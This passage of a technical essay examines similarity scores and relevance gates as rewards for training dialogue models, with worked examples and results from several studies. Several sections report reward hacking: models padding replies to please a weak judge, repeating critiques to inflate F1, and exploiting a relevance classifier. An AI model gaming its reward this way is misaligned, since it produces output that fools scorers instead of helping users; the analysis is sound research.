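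Gupta and colleagues found that human replies scored higher than the models on BLEU-2 when compared with five references (0.164 against 0.106 for the best model). Their models were weaker than DialoGPT, and the same worker wrote the human reply and most of its references, which may have increased the overlap. One of the simplest models still scored slightly higher than the human replies on vector extrema (0.619 against 0.613) and greedy matching (0.765 against 0.756).

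### Rating the references

DeltaBLEU accounts for differences in reference quality by giving each reference a weight from −1 to +1 based on human ratings. Galley and colleagues started with Twitter exchanges rated at least 4 out of 5 on average. For each one, they searched 29 million exchanges for similar messages and replies and took the 15 best matches as further references. They also added the original message, treating it as a reply that just repeats what was said. Five people then rated how well each candidate fitted the original conversation.

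Some of the borrowed replies fit badly. In a conversation about a disappointed pair of cousins, "the weather in russia is very cool" got a weight of −0.7. Others fit better than the conversation's original reply. In an exchange about a five-lap race, the original reply got 0.3 and a borrowed one got 0.8.

Each matching word or phrase counts for the weight of the best-rated reference that contains it. The denominator uses the highest weight available for that context:

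precision = Σ (matches × best weight among references with the match) / Σ (words or phrases in the reply × best weight of any reference)

Suppose a context has two references with no words in common, weighted 0.9 and 0.3. A reply that copies the first has a precision of 1, and one that copies the second has a precision of 0.3 / 0.9, or one third. Ordinary BLEU would give both a precision of 1. With the weights, a reply can score higher than the original by matching a better reference, but no reply can score higher than a copy of the best-rated reference.

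Galley and colleagues tested this by comparing pairs of systems on batches of 100 replies. They calculated how closely the difference in the two systems' scores tracked the difference in their human ratings.

| References | BLEU (Spearman) | DeltaBLEU (Spearman) |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Those with a weight of at least 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| All | 0.32 | 0.48 |

Adding the poorer references slightly lowered BLEU's correlation with human judgments but raised deltaBLEU's, so the ratings made even bad replies useful as examples of what not to write. However, these correlations are for batches of replies, and the correlations for single replies, which are what is scored in GRPO, are far lower.

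Collecting the ratings also requires the human labor that similarity scores were meant to avoid. The 76,052 training examples in Gandhi and colleagues' dialogue experiment would need about 5.7 million ratings, assuming 15 extra references per context and five ratings per reference. People would have to give these ratings only once, whereas a human rater in the training loop would have to judge new replies at every step.

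Shi and colleagues trained a model, RADE, that reads the context, the reference and the new reply and predicts a score for each reply, so the new reply can score higher than the reference. Its Spearman correlations with human ratings were 0.57 on Twitter, 0.85 on EmpatheticDialogues and 0.47 on PersonaChat, compared with 0.24 to 0.29 for BERTScore. Part of this lead comes from training on ratings from the same three collections. Before that step, RADE reached 0.49, 0.60 and 0.39, still well above BERTScore, but it had already been trained on more than 54,000 rated examples. RADE is better described as a reward model that takes a reference as input than as a similarity score.

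### What more references leave unrepaired

Extra references mainly help with good replies that differ greatly from the original, and even there the gains level off. Gupta and colleagues found that correlations rose sharply up to three to five references, then slowly, and levelled off at around eight. They conclude that four to eight references cover the possible replies well enough. But if coverage had been the main remaining problem and eight references had solved it, the correlations should have levelled off much higher. Mehri, who worked on that study, wrote with Eskenazi a year later that covering all possible replies was infeasible. The levelling off and the infeasibility both make sense if each new reference covers only a little more of a very large space. Gupta and colleagues suggest collecting fewer references for "Would you like to dance?" than for "What did you do yesterday?"

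Collecting more references doesn't make them helpful. The workers in that study had instructions to write diverse replies, but not to solve the speaker's problem. If ten forum members all advise waiting for a patch, their replies provide ten references, but a reply with the fix that would restore the wifi would still have little similarity to any of them.

With a maximum, extra references can even reward more bad replies, because a match with any one of them is enough. In the DailyDialog sample, workers rated 5% of the original replies and 8% of the new ones as neutral or worse. If these were spread independently, the chance that a context with one original and four new references has at least one such reply would be

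1 − 0.95 × 0.92⁴ ≈ 0.32

In almost a third of contexts, a model could earn full marks by copying a bad reference reply. The true share is probably lower, since careless workers write several bad replies in a row, but every unrated reference adds to the risk. Each reference also allows high scores for replies that nearly copy it but get a number wrong or leave out a "not".

Without ratings, the maximum also gives the same score to a reply that matches a good reference and one that matches a merely acceptable reference. If the 911 exchange has all five replies as references, "When was this break-in?" and "Is anyone hurt or injured?" both score 1, even if someone is bleeding. Better references would help more here than more of them. That may be partly why BLEU with five references does so much better in assistant tasks, where the references are usually attempts to answer the user's question.

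## What a dialogue model learns when similarity is the reward

In many recorded conversations, one person suggests a film to a friend. Some friends accept and others refuse. Training compares the model's reply with one reference at a time, and the model can't predict which answer that reference will contain. Training therefore favours the reply with the highest average similarity to the references, which may be a reply that few people ever gave.

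### The best reply on average

Suppose people answer a message in several ways, and reply i makes up a share pᵢ of the answers. Its embedding hᵢ has length 1, and so does the embedding v of the model's reply, so the cosine between them is v · hᵢ. The model's average reward is

Σᵢ pᵢ (v · hᵢ) = v · m, where m = Σᵢ pᵢ hᵢ

Here m is the mean of the human replies' vectors. The product v · m is largest when v points in the same direction as m, and it then equals the length of m. Averaging over several references favours vague replies for the same reason. With one reference per context, the averaging happens during training instead.

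Suppose half of the friends say "No, let's go for a run" and the other half say "Yes, let's see the Turing film", and the vectors of the two replies are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Then m is (0.5, 0.5), which has a length of 0.71. A model that always refuses gets a cosine of 1 half the time and 0 the other half, so it averages 0.5. A model that always accepts gets the same average. If the vector of "Maybe, what were you thinking of?" lies halfway between the two, that reply gets 0.71 every time.

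GRPO never computes this average, but its updates add up to the same preference. The table shows the advantages in a group that contains all three replies:

| Reply | Reference refuses | Reference accepts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No, let's go for a run." | 1.03 | −1.36 | −0.16 |
| "Yes, let's see the Turing film." | −1.36 | 1.03 | −0.16 |
| "Maybe, what were you thinking of?" | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

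The vague reply never has the highest score in its group, but it is the only reply with a positive advantage on average. A developer who looked at groups one at a time would think the reward was working, because the matching answer scores highest in each.

Hedging has less of an advantage when people agree. If 80% of the friends refuse, a refusal averages 0.80 and the halfway reply still gets 0.71. The best direction now leans strongly towards the refusal and would score 0.82, only slightly more than the refusal.

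The calculation treats every direction as available, but a model can only earn rewards for texts it can write. There may be no text near the mean, or only a garbled one that the model is very unlikely to produce. In that case, the best choice is the reply with the highest average score among those the model can realistically produce.

### Predicting replies instead of resembling them

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning uses the same human replies in a different way. It raises the log-probability of the reply that the person actually gave. If the model gives reply i the probability qᵢ, its average score is

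Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

which is largest when qᵢ = pᵢ for every reply. The best model therefore gives each reply its true share. It would refuse the film half the time and accept it half the time, and it would say "maybe" only as often as people do.

With a similarity reward, a policy's average score is a weighted average of its replies' scores, so it is highest when the policy always gives the single best-scoring reply. Suppose 60% of forum members tell the laptop owner whose wifi stopped working after an update to wait for a patch, 25% make a joke and 15% explain how to restore the old driver. Suppose also that the vectors for these replies are at right angles and that no other text has a vector between them. The replies' average similarities are then 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, so the trained model always advises waiting. A model trained on log-probability would give the working fix 15% of the time. Neither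 method takes into account that the owner needs the fix.

The model that gives each reply as often as people do would also score lower on similarity, averaging 0.60² + 0.25² + 0.15² = 0.445, compared with 0.60 for the model that always advises waiting. A low similarity score can therefore mean that a model reproduces the variety of human replies.

### What weakens the pull towards the mean

The penalty for drifting away from an earlier copy of the model preserves some variety. It is called a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence that measures the drift. If the starting model gives reply y the probability q₀(y), the average reward of y is R(y), and the penalty has the weight β, the best policy is

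q(y) ∝ q₀(y) × exp(R(y) / β)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to". If a vague reply that scores 0.71 and a definite reply that scores 0.50 start out equally probable, the vague one ends up about eight times as probable as the definite one with β = 0.1, and about a billion times as probable with β = 0.01. The formula only roughly describes GRPO, which also rescales the rewards, and training normally stops long before the optimum. But the formula shows that a small penalty preserves little of the original variety if training continues for long enough.

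*Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* used a reward threshold to ignore noise among poor outputs, but such a threshold can also remove the advantage of hedging. With a threshold of 0.56, the halfway reply gets (0.71 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), about 0.33, whichever answer the reference contains. A definite reply gets 1 or 0 and still averages 0.50, so it now scores higher on average than the halfway reply.

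This depends on the encoder. If its vectors are closer together, with a cosine of 0.60 between the refusal and the acceptance, the halfway reply has a cosine of 0.89 to both. With the same threshold, the halfway reply gets a reward of 0.76, and a definite reply gets 0.55 on average.

*Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* has a parameter that makes high similarities count for more. One way to do this is to raise the cosine to a power. Suppose two human replies are equally likely and their embeddings are at right angles. With the fourth power, a reply that matches one of them still averages 0.50, while a reply halfway between them falls from 0.71 to 0.25.

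Pappone and colleagues subtracted the reply's similarity to an average text from the reward. If a is the average text's vector, scaled to length 1, the expected reward becomes proportional to v · (m − a). This discourages replies that would fit almost any conversation, such as "Sounds good". But the reward still depends on the mean of the replies to this particular message, so a "maybe" about the film can still score higher than a yes or a no.

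### A judge that rewarded long replies

The cosine experiments so far concerned tasks such as translation and explaining exam answers. For conversation, the most direct evidence comes from studies in which an LLM judge rated similarity. Gandhi and colleagues trained the language model Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct to write the next turn in everyday conversations from DailyDialog. Another copy of the same model gave each reply two scores from 0 to 1, one for expressing the same meaning and intent as the human reply and one for including all of its relevant information. The reward was the sum of the two scores.

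Gandhi and colleagues had also considered rewarding style and the speaker's intention. They dropped both because scores from Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest judge they tried, correlated with human ratings at only about 0.35 on 50 examples. For the two scores they kept, the correlations were above 0.5.

One version of the model replied immediately, while another wrote out some reasoning first. The reward rose steadily for both, to about 1.4 without reasoning and 1.8 with it. For comparison, Gandhi and colleagues trained two more models on the log-probability of the human replies. One used ordinary fine-tuning. The other wrote a line of reasoning, z, before the reply, and training maximized

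the average over z of log p(y\* | x, z)

This average is a lower bound on the log-probability of y\* with all possible lines of reasoning taken into account. Training simultaneously made the human reply more probable after the reasoning and reinforced reasoning that had made the reply more probable.

Two annotators then read 100 conversations for each model, with the human reply and the model's reply shown in random order. They chose the more natural and appropriate reply or called a tie.

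| Model | Mean log-probability of the human reply | Win rate against the human reply |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −3.56 | 36.50% |
| Judge's reward, no reasoning | −4.4 | No wins |
| Judge's reward, with reasoning | −10.2 | No wins |
| Fine-tuning | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Latent reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |

If the log-probabilities are averages per token, the starting model gave a typical token of the human reply a probability of about 3%. Fine-tuning raised this to 18%. Training on the judge's reward lowered it to about 1% without reasoning and to 0.004% with reasoning.

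The fall in log-probability is weak evidence by itself. Any reward that concentrates the policy on a few high-scoring replies will make most human replies less probable, even if the high-scoring replies are excellent. The comparisons by people are stronger evidence, though there are few of them. Fine-tuning and latent reasoning differ by only five votes out of 200, which doesn't show that latent reasoning gives better replies. But the starting model won more than a third of its comparisons while the judge-trained models won none, and chance can't plausibly explain that difference.

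The replies were extremely long, kept agreeing with the other speaker, repeated details of the conversation and asked unnecessary questions. Some copied recent turns word for word. Others used parentheses to offer several alternative lines in one reply, a hedge like the "maybe" in the film example. Gandhi and colleagues filtered out some of the simpler tricks and tried a reward based on length, but the model found other tricks. All the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5.

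### Why adding more can pay

A cosine reward should favour vague replies, but this judge's reward led to very long ones. One likely reason is the completeness score, which works like recall: it depends on how much of the human reply's information the model's reply contains. If there is a 5% chance that the human reply makes the same point as an extra sentence, adding that sentence raises the expected recall a little and can never lower it. If nothing else in the reward counts against length, the highest-scoring reply includes everything that a person might have said.

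*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in reward models that write critiques of two replies before choosing the better one. The models earned one reward for choosing correctly and another if their critiques resembled a human critic's. At first, the researchers measured resemblance by recall, the share of the human's points that the model also made. The models learned to write too many critiques, so the reward rose while their benchmark results got worse.

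Suppose the human critic makes two points:

| Model's critique | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points, 1 of them a match | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 12 points, 2 of them matches | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| The first critique, with its matching point repeated 8 more times | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.62 |

Recall doubles when the model makes twelve points instead of three, but F1 falls because it also accounts for precision. The researchers therefore switched to F1. Late in long training runs, the models exploited F1 too, by repeating identical critiques. The last row shows that this can raise F1 above 0.5, the level at which the model earned the extra reward, if the scorer counts every repetition as a match. The researchers then told the LLM that computed the similarity to check for repeated arguments first.

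Recall was accurate on fixed texts but failed once a model could change what it wrote to raise the score. On 49 critiques that the researchers had labelled by hand, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the sound ones with 94% accuracy when it used recall. The best F1 version reached 92%, a difference of one critique. Without the human critique to compare against, Gemini reached only 73%.

The F1 reward helped before the repetition set in. Two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, became better at choosing between replies than versions rewarded only for the correct choice. This is evidence for similarity as a reward, but under favourable conditions. People wrote the human critiques to identify what was wrong with a reply, and a model that chose the wrong reply received no reward, even if its critique resembled the human's. The same check isn't available for a casual answer to a friend, because there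 is no correct choice.

### A similarity reward that did not collapse

Wang and colleagues, who compared rewards for similarity and human-likeness in models that play a particular user, built several safeguards into their similarity reward. The judge rates from 0 to 1 how well the model's reply matches each key point of the real one, and the average is the coverage, C. With a penalty, P, for unsupported, irrelevant or generic content, the score is

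score = max(0, C − P)

The score is 0 if the reply copies the conversation without quoting it, or if it answers like an assistant when the real user asked a question.

These rules change which reply to John scores best. A "maybe" might match either answer at 0.5 and lose 0.2 for being generic, which leaves 0.3 every time. A definite answer gets about 1 when it matches the real user's answer and 0 when it doesn't, so it averages 0.5. The penalty also makes it risky to add points the real user probably didn't make.

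Training also included a separate deduction for length. Reddit replies had to be 0.8 to 1.1 times as long as the real reply, and chat replies 0.6 to 1.4 times. A Reddit reply twice as long as the real one lost about 0.12, a large deduction because similarity scores were low. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the finished models, replies from versions trained for human-likeness got only about 3 to 5 points out of 100 for similarity. The similarity-trained model may therefore have learned, in part, how long a reply should be.

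The model had 8 billion parameters and had already been fine-tuned on real users' replies. It sampled four replies per context, and the judge was Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has 397 billion parameters.

In the test with 360 people, the model trained with the similarity reward had a 50% win rate against real replies in chats, practically the same as the starting model's 49%. On Reddit, the win rate rose from 41% to 52%, which is unlikely to be chance because the two 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. The human-likeness reward's seven-point lead in chats was statistically significant, but its two-point deficit on Reddit was not.

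Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the model trained with the similarity reward and the one trained with the human-likeness reward comparable scores for similarity to the real replies, both higher than the starting model's. A particular user's next message is hard to predict, so training a model to write plausible messages may bring it about as close to that message as training it to match the message directly.

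Sonnet also rated how closely each reply engaged with the particular conversation and user. In both settings, these ratings were higher after training with the similarity reward than for the starting model. They should have fallen if the reward had led to vague replies. The increase is consistent with the scoring rules, which penalize generic content. Plain cosine similarity has no such penalty, so these results don't show whether using it as the reward would lead to vague replies.

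Some individual replies were still rather empty. In an example from a separate set of task-oriented conversations, an assistant tells a user that a luxury ride is available. The real user asks when it will arrive, while the model trained for similarity writes, "Great! Can you confirm the ride is confirmed and ready to go."

### Why the results differ

The two studies seem to disagree about whether a model can safely train on judged similarity, but they tested very different versions of it.

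| | Gandhi and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 3 billion parameters, a general assistant | 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on real replies |
| Judge | 3 billion parameters | 397 billion parameters |
| Deduction for extra content | None in the two scores | Yes |
| Control of length | Filters and a length reward, which led to other tricks | Deduction outside a range around the real length |
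| Question for human judges | Which reply is more natural and appropriate? | Which reply did this user write? |

Neither study changed these features one at a time, so their separate contributions are unknown. The choice of judge probably mattered, because the tricks that fooled the small judge worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5. Controlling length doesn't seem to be enough when the judge is weak, since Gandhi and colleagues tried it without success.

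The weight of the KL penalty is an unlikely explanation. Wang and colleagues set it to 0.001, and Gandhi and colleagues report 0.001 in one place and 0.01 in another, so Gandhi and colleagues' penalty was at least as strong. But the penalty in the later study kept the policy close to a model that already wrote like a person, while the penalty in the earlier study kept it close to an assistant. In the chats, the fine-tuned model was already at 49%, and reinforcement learning only had to avoid making it worse.

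The studies also seem to disagree about log-probability. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a reward based on the log-probability of the real reply did worse than the other two rewards, according to LLM judges. This is a weak test of the method that did best for Gandhi and colleagues, because Wang and colleagues kept the part that reinforces useful reasoning but dropped the part that trains the model to write the human reply after that reasoning. They dropped it to make training more stable. They also left this version out of the test with people.

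Both studies measured how well a model's reply could pass for or replace a person's, not whether it helped anyone. A reply that is too long and accommodating for small talk might still give someone with a broken laptop useful detail. So neither a 50% win rate nor a failure to win any comparisons proves how helpful the replies were. Experiments on assistant instructions are more relevant to helpfulness because the user wants something done.

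### When similarity is the goal

When the goal is to simulate a particular person, similarity to that person's reply is close to what we want, so a similarity reward ought to do well. *HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on comments, reviews, emails and chats from about 26,000 people. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO and used GPT-5 mini to compare the attitudes and intentions in the model's reply with those in the person's, such as sympathy for the victims of a fire or anger at a policy. The model scored lower if its reply left out some of the person's attitudes or intentions or added others.

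A different judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the results on new conversations. On average over six datasets, similarity rose only from 9.5 to 10.3 out of 100, or from 8.4 to 10.4 for versions that reasoned before replying. Fine-tuning on the real replies lowered it from 9.5 to 6.5. Wu and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model imitated people's tone well but wrote too much and often took the opposite side from the real user. Some of this disagreement is expected from a model that expresses each opinion as often as people hold it, because it will often pick an opinion that the particular user doesn't hold.

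Wu and colleagues attribute the small gain from the similarity reward to its combining several traits into a single score. Suppose a real comment expresses sympathy, opposes a policy and is sarcastic, and three replies each match only one of these traits, a different one each time. If each reply scores one third, their GRPO advantages are all zero, and the model learns nothing from what each got right.

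Their own method, HumanLM, adds a separate training task in which the model describes one aspect of the user's likely reaction at a time, such as emotion, goal or stance, and the judge scores that description against the real reply. The model still trains on the similarity of whole replies. HumanLM raised the average to 13.2. It also increased the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the model's replies and the real ones by 7.5% over the untrained model with reasoning, although cosine similarity was not part of the reward.

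Wu and colleagues then asked 111 online workers to write their own reply to a Reddit post and compare it with replies from three models, all of which reasoned first. Of the workers, 46 judged HumanLM's reply the most similar to their own, 34 chose the untrained model's, and 31 chose that of the model trained with the plain similarity reward. On the benchmark's own Reddit data, the plain reward had raised the judge's similarity score from 20.4 to 23.8, but the workers chose that model's reply no more often than the untrained model's.

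## Relevance gates

Rewarding a model for similarity to a human reply can reinforce replies that make no sense in the conversation. In Liu and colleagues' example, a friend has "never felt more sad" and the human reply offers to listen, but "i know, i'm just so happy for you!!!!!!!" still got high embedding scores. One possible repair is to also score how well a reply fits the conversation, and to count similarity only to the extent that the reply fits. Such a rule can be called a "relevance gate", though the term is not established. Papers on related ideas use the terms hybrid metrics, gated rewards and multiplicative rewards.

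Let s be the reply's similarity to the reference and g its fit to the context, both between 0 and 1. A gate can take three simple forms:

hard gate = s if g ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise

product = g × s

minimum = the smaller of g and s

None of these gated scores can exceed the similarity s. The hard gate returns either s or 0, the product multiplies s by a number no greater than 1, and the minimum is at most s. A gate can therefore lower an undeserved high score, but it can't raise the score of a good reply that differs from the reference.

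The table applies the formulas to four replies to the sad friend, with τ = 0.5. The values of s and g are invented for illustration.

| Reply | s | g | Hard gate | Product | Minimum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near and fitting: "I've got time. Tell me everything." | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Near but wrong: "i know, i'm just so happy for you!!!!!!!" | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
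| Different and good: "Do you want me to come over?" | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Generic: "Okay, thanks for letting me know." | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

All three gates move the absurd reply from second place to last. The offer to come over never scores above 0.40, but its advantage can still rise because GRPO compares replies with one another. In this group, its advantage is −1.24 on similarity alone and −0.15 with the product, which lowers the other scores more. The hard gate and the minimum still rank the generic reply above the offer.

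### What an average or a maximum lets through

Unlike a gate, the mean and the maximum can raise the score of a good reply that differs from the reference. The offer to come over gets 0.65 from the mean and 0.90 from the maximum. But both formulas also raise the score of a stock reply that suits a whole class of messages, such as "I'm sorry to hear that" after any bad news. If this reply has a fit of 0.90 and a similarity of 0.30, the mean gives it 0.60 and the maximum 0.90, while the product gives it 0.27. The maximum also leaves the absurd reply at 0.75, because it takes the higher of the two scores.

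*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) compares adding and multiplying a quality reward, R, and a brevity score, S, under GRPO. In the sum R + λS, brevity contributes λ × (S − mean S) to a reply's reward relative to the group, however bad the reply is. In the product, the corresponding term is R × (S − mean S), so brevity counts for little when quality is low. In the paper's experiments, adding the two led the model to shorten its output rapidly while the quality reward fell, at every λ tried, but multiplying them did not.

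A sum of similarity and relevance has the same weakness, since a policy can raise it with any reply that the relevance scorer rates highly. *EAPO* (2026) nevertheless trains models to answer open-ended questions using a weighted sum of four rewards: one for format, two for closeness to the reference, and one from an LLM judge of the model's reasoning. A high score on one reward can make up for a low score on another.

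*StructReward* (2026) uses a compromise for reasoning about images. A correct final answer earns 0.25 on its own, and matching the reference's steps earns up to 0.75 more, but only if the final answer is correct. The equivalent in dialogue would be

reward = 0.25 × g + 0.75 × g × s

This gives the generic reply a score of 0.38 and the offer to come over a score of 0.50, so the good reply now ranks clearly higher. But a reply with no similarity to the human reply can earn 0.25 by exploiting errors in the relevance scorer. Reasoning tasks mostly avoid this problem because a program can check the final answer.

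### Where the relevance score comes from

The simplest way to compute g is to take the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the user's message and the reply. However, a reply that repeats the message word for word then gets the maximum score, and a good answer may resemble the question very little. For example, if a user asks "Can I take ibuprofen with my new tablets?", repeating the question scores higher than answering "Best avoid it, the two don't mix."

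Copying of this kind occurs when training rewards attention to a question. *Multi-Objective Aligned Small Language Model Framework for SUD Patient Dialogue Generation* (Naduvilakandy, Jang and Al Hasan, 2026) used GRPO to train a model to play patients in addiction counselling. When the only reward was for how much of the model's internal attention went to the counsellor's question, the replies had a ROUGE-1, a measure of shared words, of 0.65 against the question. With the full reward, which also covered the patient's psychology and the length of the reply, the score was 0.09. The attention reward did not measure the relevance of the text, but a reward for cosine similarity to the question would encourage copying even more directly.

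A classifier can learn relevance from recorded conversations without human ratings. It sees some contexts with their true next turns and others with turns from elsewhere in the collection, and learns to tell them apart. If training includes k random turns for every true one, an ideal classifier gives the probability

g = p(y given x) / [p(y given x) + k × p(y)]

where p(y given x) is how often people give reply y in this context and p(y) is how often they give it overall. A reply that is equally common everywhere gets 1 / (1 + k), which is 0.20 for k = 4. A reply that is 20 times as common after this message gets 20 / 24, or 0.83. An ideal classifier would therefore mark down exactly the generic replies that a cosine reward favours. The formula also shows that a threshold has no fixed meaning, because the same generic reply gets 0.50 if k = 1.

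Real classifiers fall short of this ideal. Like encoders trained on matching pairs, they can succeed mostly by recognizing the topic. *WeaSuL* (Khandelwal, 2021) makes the task harder by cutting a conversation in two and either replacing one part or shuffling the turns within it. The classifier still learns only from conversations and damaged copies of them, while a policy in training may produce text unlike either.

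Next-sentence prediction is the same task under another name. The language encoder BERT learned it during its original training, so it is a convenient starting point. An LLM judge can also follow instructions, such as to check who is speaking to whom, but it costs more and has its own biases. If the judge also reads the reference, a separate gate may be unnecessary.

Even a perfect relevance score wouldn't measure helpfulness. When the laptop owner asks how to restore the wifi, "just wait for the patch", "have you tried shouting at it" and the steps for restoring the old driver all pass the gate because they fit the conversation. The advice to wait then gets the highest similarity score because it matches the reference. A chatbot's promise to a 911 caller that help is on its way would also pass, even if no one has sent help.

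### Gates under GRPO

A hard gate, like a threshold on similarity, gives GRPO nothing to learn from when every reply in a group fails. If each reply passes with probability p, all n replies fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When one reply in ten passes, this happens in 66% of groups of four and 19% of groups of 16.

When only one reply in a group passes the hard gate, its advantage is √(n − 1), or 1.73 in a group of four, whether its similarity is 0.90 or 0.10. Early in training, when few replies pass, the gate therefore strongly reinforces any reply that does, including "Okay, thanks for letting me know."

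Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, show that an all-or-nothing reward can discard useful information. They trained a model to write small web applications, which it did successfully 26.85% of the time before reinforcement learning. A reward of 1 for meeting every requirement and 0 otherwise raised this to only 27.00%, while a graded reward raised it to 33.00%. The graded reward was 0 for invalid format or code, 0.1 for code that failed to run, and between 0.2 and 1 for a working application, depending on how many requirements it met and how serious the failures were. Because this reward graded partial successes as well as the gates, the result doesn't show what softer gates would achieve alone.

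The product and the minimum avoid most all-zero groups, but they can behave very differently when no reply is close to the reference. The next group, again with invented scores, has nearly equal similarities:

| s | g | Product | Advantage with the product | Minimum | Advantage with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.180 | 1.24 | 0.20 | −0.45 |
| 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.066 | −1.37 | 0.22 | 1.34 |
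| 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.105 | −0.48 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.152 | 0.60 | 0.19 | −1.34 |

The product ranks the replies by relevance, since their similarities hardly differ. With the minimum, relevance has no effect because it is never the smaller number. GRPO then turns differences of 0.01 in similarity into full-sized advantages, and the least relevant reply gets the largest. Similarity is a poor guide to quality among replies far from the reference, so the product is the better choice for such groups.

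With the product, rescaling the similarity scores no longer cancels out and can change which reply wins. Raw BERTScores average about 0.83 even for unrelated English sentences, so the product depends mostly on g. Suppose one reply has a raw score of 0.95 and a fit of 0.70, while another has 0.86 and 0.80. Their products are 0.67 and 0.69, so the second wins. If the scores are rescaled so that 0.83 becomes 0, the similarities become 0.71 and 0.18, the products become 0.49 and 0.14, and the first wins. Negative cosines need to be set to 0 before multiplying, because a fit of 0.50 would otherwise raise a score of −0.20 to −0.10.

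### Combined scores as metrics

An early test of these formulas in dialogue concerned a metric rather than a reward. Tao, Mou and colleagues (2017), in *RUBER*, combined a similarity score with a relevance score for replies on a Chinese forum. For similarity, they kept both the largest and the smallest value that any word has in each dimension and took the cosine. For relevance, they trained a network on about 1.4 million examples to score each true reply higher than a random one by some margin. They rescaled both scores to the range from 0 to 1 and combined them in four ways. Nine volunteers rated replies from a retrieval system and a neural one as bad, borderline or good. These are the Spearman correlations with the ratings:

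| Score | Retrieval system | Neural system |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity alone | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Message–reply cosine alone | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Trained relevance score alone | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Minimum | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Geometric mean | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Maximum | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Average agreement between raters | 0.50 | 0.47 |

The geometric mean, √(g × s), ranks replies in the same order as the product, so the two have the same Spearman correlation. The table therefore covers two gates. Both did much better than similarity alone, but only a little better than the trained relevance score alone, and no better than the arithmetic mean. Most of the improvement came from taking the context into account rather than from gating. The maximum, which Tao and colleagues call "too lenient", did worse than relevance alone. The reported p-values imply about 300 replies for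 the neural system, too few to rank its three best combinations.

*PONE* (2020) describes the original RUBER's performance as very bad in most cases and instead uses a successor from *Better Automatic Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems with Contextualized Embeddings* (2019), which keeps the two-part design but replaces the fixed word vectors with BERT's. In the 2023 study that separated replies by their closeness to the reference, Zhao and colleagues tested RUBER on the distant ones. Its Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.17 on DailyDialog and −0.06 on PersonaChat.

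That study also introduced a metric with a gate in an unusual place:

score = g × I(x, y) + I(y, y\*)

Here g is the probability from next-sentence prediction, and I is an estimate of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one text reduces uncertainty about another. The gate controls the context's contribution, while similarity to the reference is added without a gate. A reply unlike the reference can therefore score well. In one example, someone says they are going camping, and the reference replies that it is too cold. People gave "That sounds fun. i like to go to the beach" an average of 4.5 out of 5. On the same scale, the metric's score was 4.21 and BERTScore's was 2.01. A gate on BERTScore could not have raised its score.

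To see what each part contributed, Zhao and colleagues left out one at a time when computing the score. These are the Spearman correlations:

| Parts used | Near, DailyDialog | Near, PersonaChat | Far, DailyDialog | Far, PersonaChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information only | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Next-sentence prediction only | −0.05 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Both | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.27 |

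They conclude that next-sentence prediction is crucial when replies differ from the reference. The DailyDialog figures partly support this, since the next-sentence probability alone reached 0.59 on distant replies, compared with 0.23 for BERTScore. But adding it to the other part improved the correlation by only 0.07 on DailyDialog and 0.05 on PersonaChat. This comparison may understate the value of next-sentence prediction, because the encoder had learned it in every version.

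### Training on relevance

Relevance gates matter more in training than these correlations suggest. The replies close to the reference in that study were all good, so a gate would have had little to remove. However, a policy rewarded for similarity can learn to produce more replies that are close to the reference but wrong for the context.

The relevance score can also be exploited. *CORAL* (Santra, Ghadia and colleagues, 2022) trained dialogue models with a reward for relevance that did not include similarity to a reference. The reward was the output of a classifier trained to tell true next turns from random ones, minus a fixed margin in some runs. The models learned from existing replies and, in some versions, also from replies they had generated.

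The table shows two small models trained from scratch on DailyDialog using a classifier called ESIM. The BERT classifier did the same task as ESIM but was not used in their training.

| Replies | ESIM score | BERT score | Average length in words | Share of distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.73 | 0.83 | 11.7 | 0.41 |
| Model trained on existing replies | 0.82 | 0.59 | 10.2 | 0.27 |
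| Model also trained on its own replies | 0.92 | 0.54 | 4.8 | 0.14 |

Once the model could learn from its own replies, its ESIM score rose far above the score for human replies, while its BERT score fell. Its replies became half as long and much more repetitive. This looks like reward hacking, although a third relevance metric, DEB, improved slightly. A gate that used this ESIM classifier would have accepted nearly everything the final model wrote.

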